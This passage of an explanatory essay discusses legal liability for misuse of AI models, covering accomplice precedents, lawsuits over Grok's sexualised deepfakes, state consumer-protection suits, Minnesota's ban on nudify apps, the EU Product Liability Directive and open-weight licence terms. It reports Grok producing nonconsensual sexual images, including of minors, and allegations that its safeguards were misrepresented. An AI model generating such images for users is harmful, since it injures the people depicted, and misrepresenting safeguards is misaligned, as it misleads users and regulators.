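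These decisions would probably protect the provider of an ordinary permissive tier from a claim that it was an accomplice. The tier has substantial lawful uses, and the provider would know only that some unidentified customers misuse it. A gate and a record of bans would help the provider's case, as warnings and suspensions helped Cox's. A provider that advertises help with fraud, or gives a known criminal better terms, would look much more like Direct Sales.

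The decisions do not settle whether a provider can be liable for negligence or for a defective product. The Cox case was about copyright, and a statute protects gun manufacturers from most negligence claims. AI providers also have more control than Cox, which couldn't see what its subscribers were doing or tell one person in a household from another. An AI provider that stores requests can see what each account asked for, and its own model produces the answer.

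### The lawsuits over Grok

People suing xAI over Grok's sexualised images have mostly avoided the accomplice argument. In January 2026 Ashley St. Clair sued the company over fake images of her. Her claims include defective design, defective marketing and negligence, according to MLex's *xAI faces product liability claims in New York over Grok deepfakes* (2026). If Grok is a defective product, she doesn't need to prove that xAI wanted anyone to misuse it.

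A proposed class action in California followed the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that xAI knew of the danger to women and girls but chose to profit from demand for the images. Whether misusers gathered on the model matters less here than it would for a separate permissive tier, because Grok was open to everyone on X. The plaintiffs can argue that the danger was obvious from what Grok would do for any user who asked.

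A third lawsuit, by three teenagers from Tennessee, could test whether Section 230 protects xAI. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) explains that this American law shields websites from liability for what their users post. Users wrote the requests, but Grok made the images, so xAI is in a weaker position than a website that only hosts a user's photo.

By the summer, much of the dispute was about where to hear the cases. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York refused to pause one lawsuit's transfer to Texas. xAI also wanted to move the California case to Texas, and KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that the four plaintiffs were fighting to keep it in California and to remain anonymous.

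On 23 November, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Both states accuse the companies of misleading consumers about Grok's safeguards (Popular AI, 2026, *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*). Oregon adds a second claim, that the companies broke its law on trade practices simply by making such a poorly protected product available. This second claim matters more for permissive models in general, because a company can avoid the first by being honest about how little its model refuses. Neither court has ruled on the allegations.

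Minnesota has banned the service itself. Since 1 August, apps and websites that let users make sexualised images of people without their consent have faced fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). Such a ban avoids most of the difficult questions about foreseeability and intent. It suits a feature with an obvious victim and little lawful use, but a ban on models that help find software vulnerabilities would stop security researchers as well as criminals.

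### Europe's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects. A victim still has to show that the product was defective, so a provider is not automatically liable for misuse. The directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. A known concentration of misusers could therefore count against a provider that left out an obvious safeguard. A manufacturer also can't escape liability for a defect just because the actions of someone else, such as a criminal, contributed to the harm.

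The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would do little for most victims of phishing. Someone who suffers a psychological illness after a stranger makes a fake nude of them might have a claim, but humiliation alone would not be enough.

Under the directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. This could apply to a business that removes an open-weight model's safeguards and sells access to the result. But the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an uncensored model for free may owe victims nothing under these rules.

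### Who answers for a downloaded model?

Developers of open-weight models usually publish terms that forbid harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these terms have much legal force. A licence normally relies on the licensor's copyright, but copyright probably doesn't protect a model's parameters or output in most cases. A contract might still bind the person who downloaded the model, but it doesn't bind a stranger who receives the model's output.

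Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sued to enforce such terms, even though people were openly using altered image models to make nonconsensual sexual images. In July 2026 xAI became the first to sue a user. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI accuses a South Carolina man of using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs argue that xAI is responsible for what Grok makes. xAI's claim relies on its terms of service, according to The News International's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Grok user over alleged sexualized 'deepfakes'* (2026).

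Even if xAI wins, the judgment may not help the defendant's victims or those of other users, since one man probably can't pay for much harm. The case also concerns a service that xAI runs itself, whereas the developer of a downloaded model often doesn't know who has a copy. Terms of use for downloaded models therefore do little to make the people responsible for misuse pay for it.

Victims could sue the companies that alter open-weight models and sell access to them, but holding only those companies liable may lead the original developers to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. If a weak safety standard applies only to the specialist, the developer can do less because it knows the specialist must make up the difference. The final product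 can then be less safe than with no standard. Suitable standards for both companies avoid this and can leave both better off, since each can rely on the other to do its share.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) does not find this backfiring effect in a model where several specialists compete. Minimum standards for either level increase safety in that model, though strict ones may cause the developer to leave the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophic misuse. Both models also assume that every company wants its product to be safer if safety is cheap enough, which may not be true of a company whose selling point is that its model never refuses.
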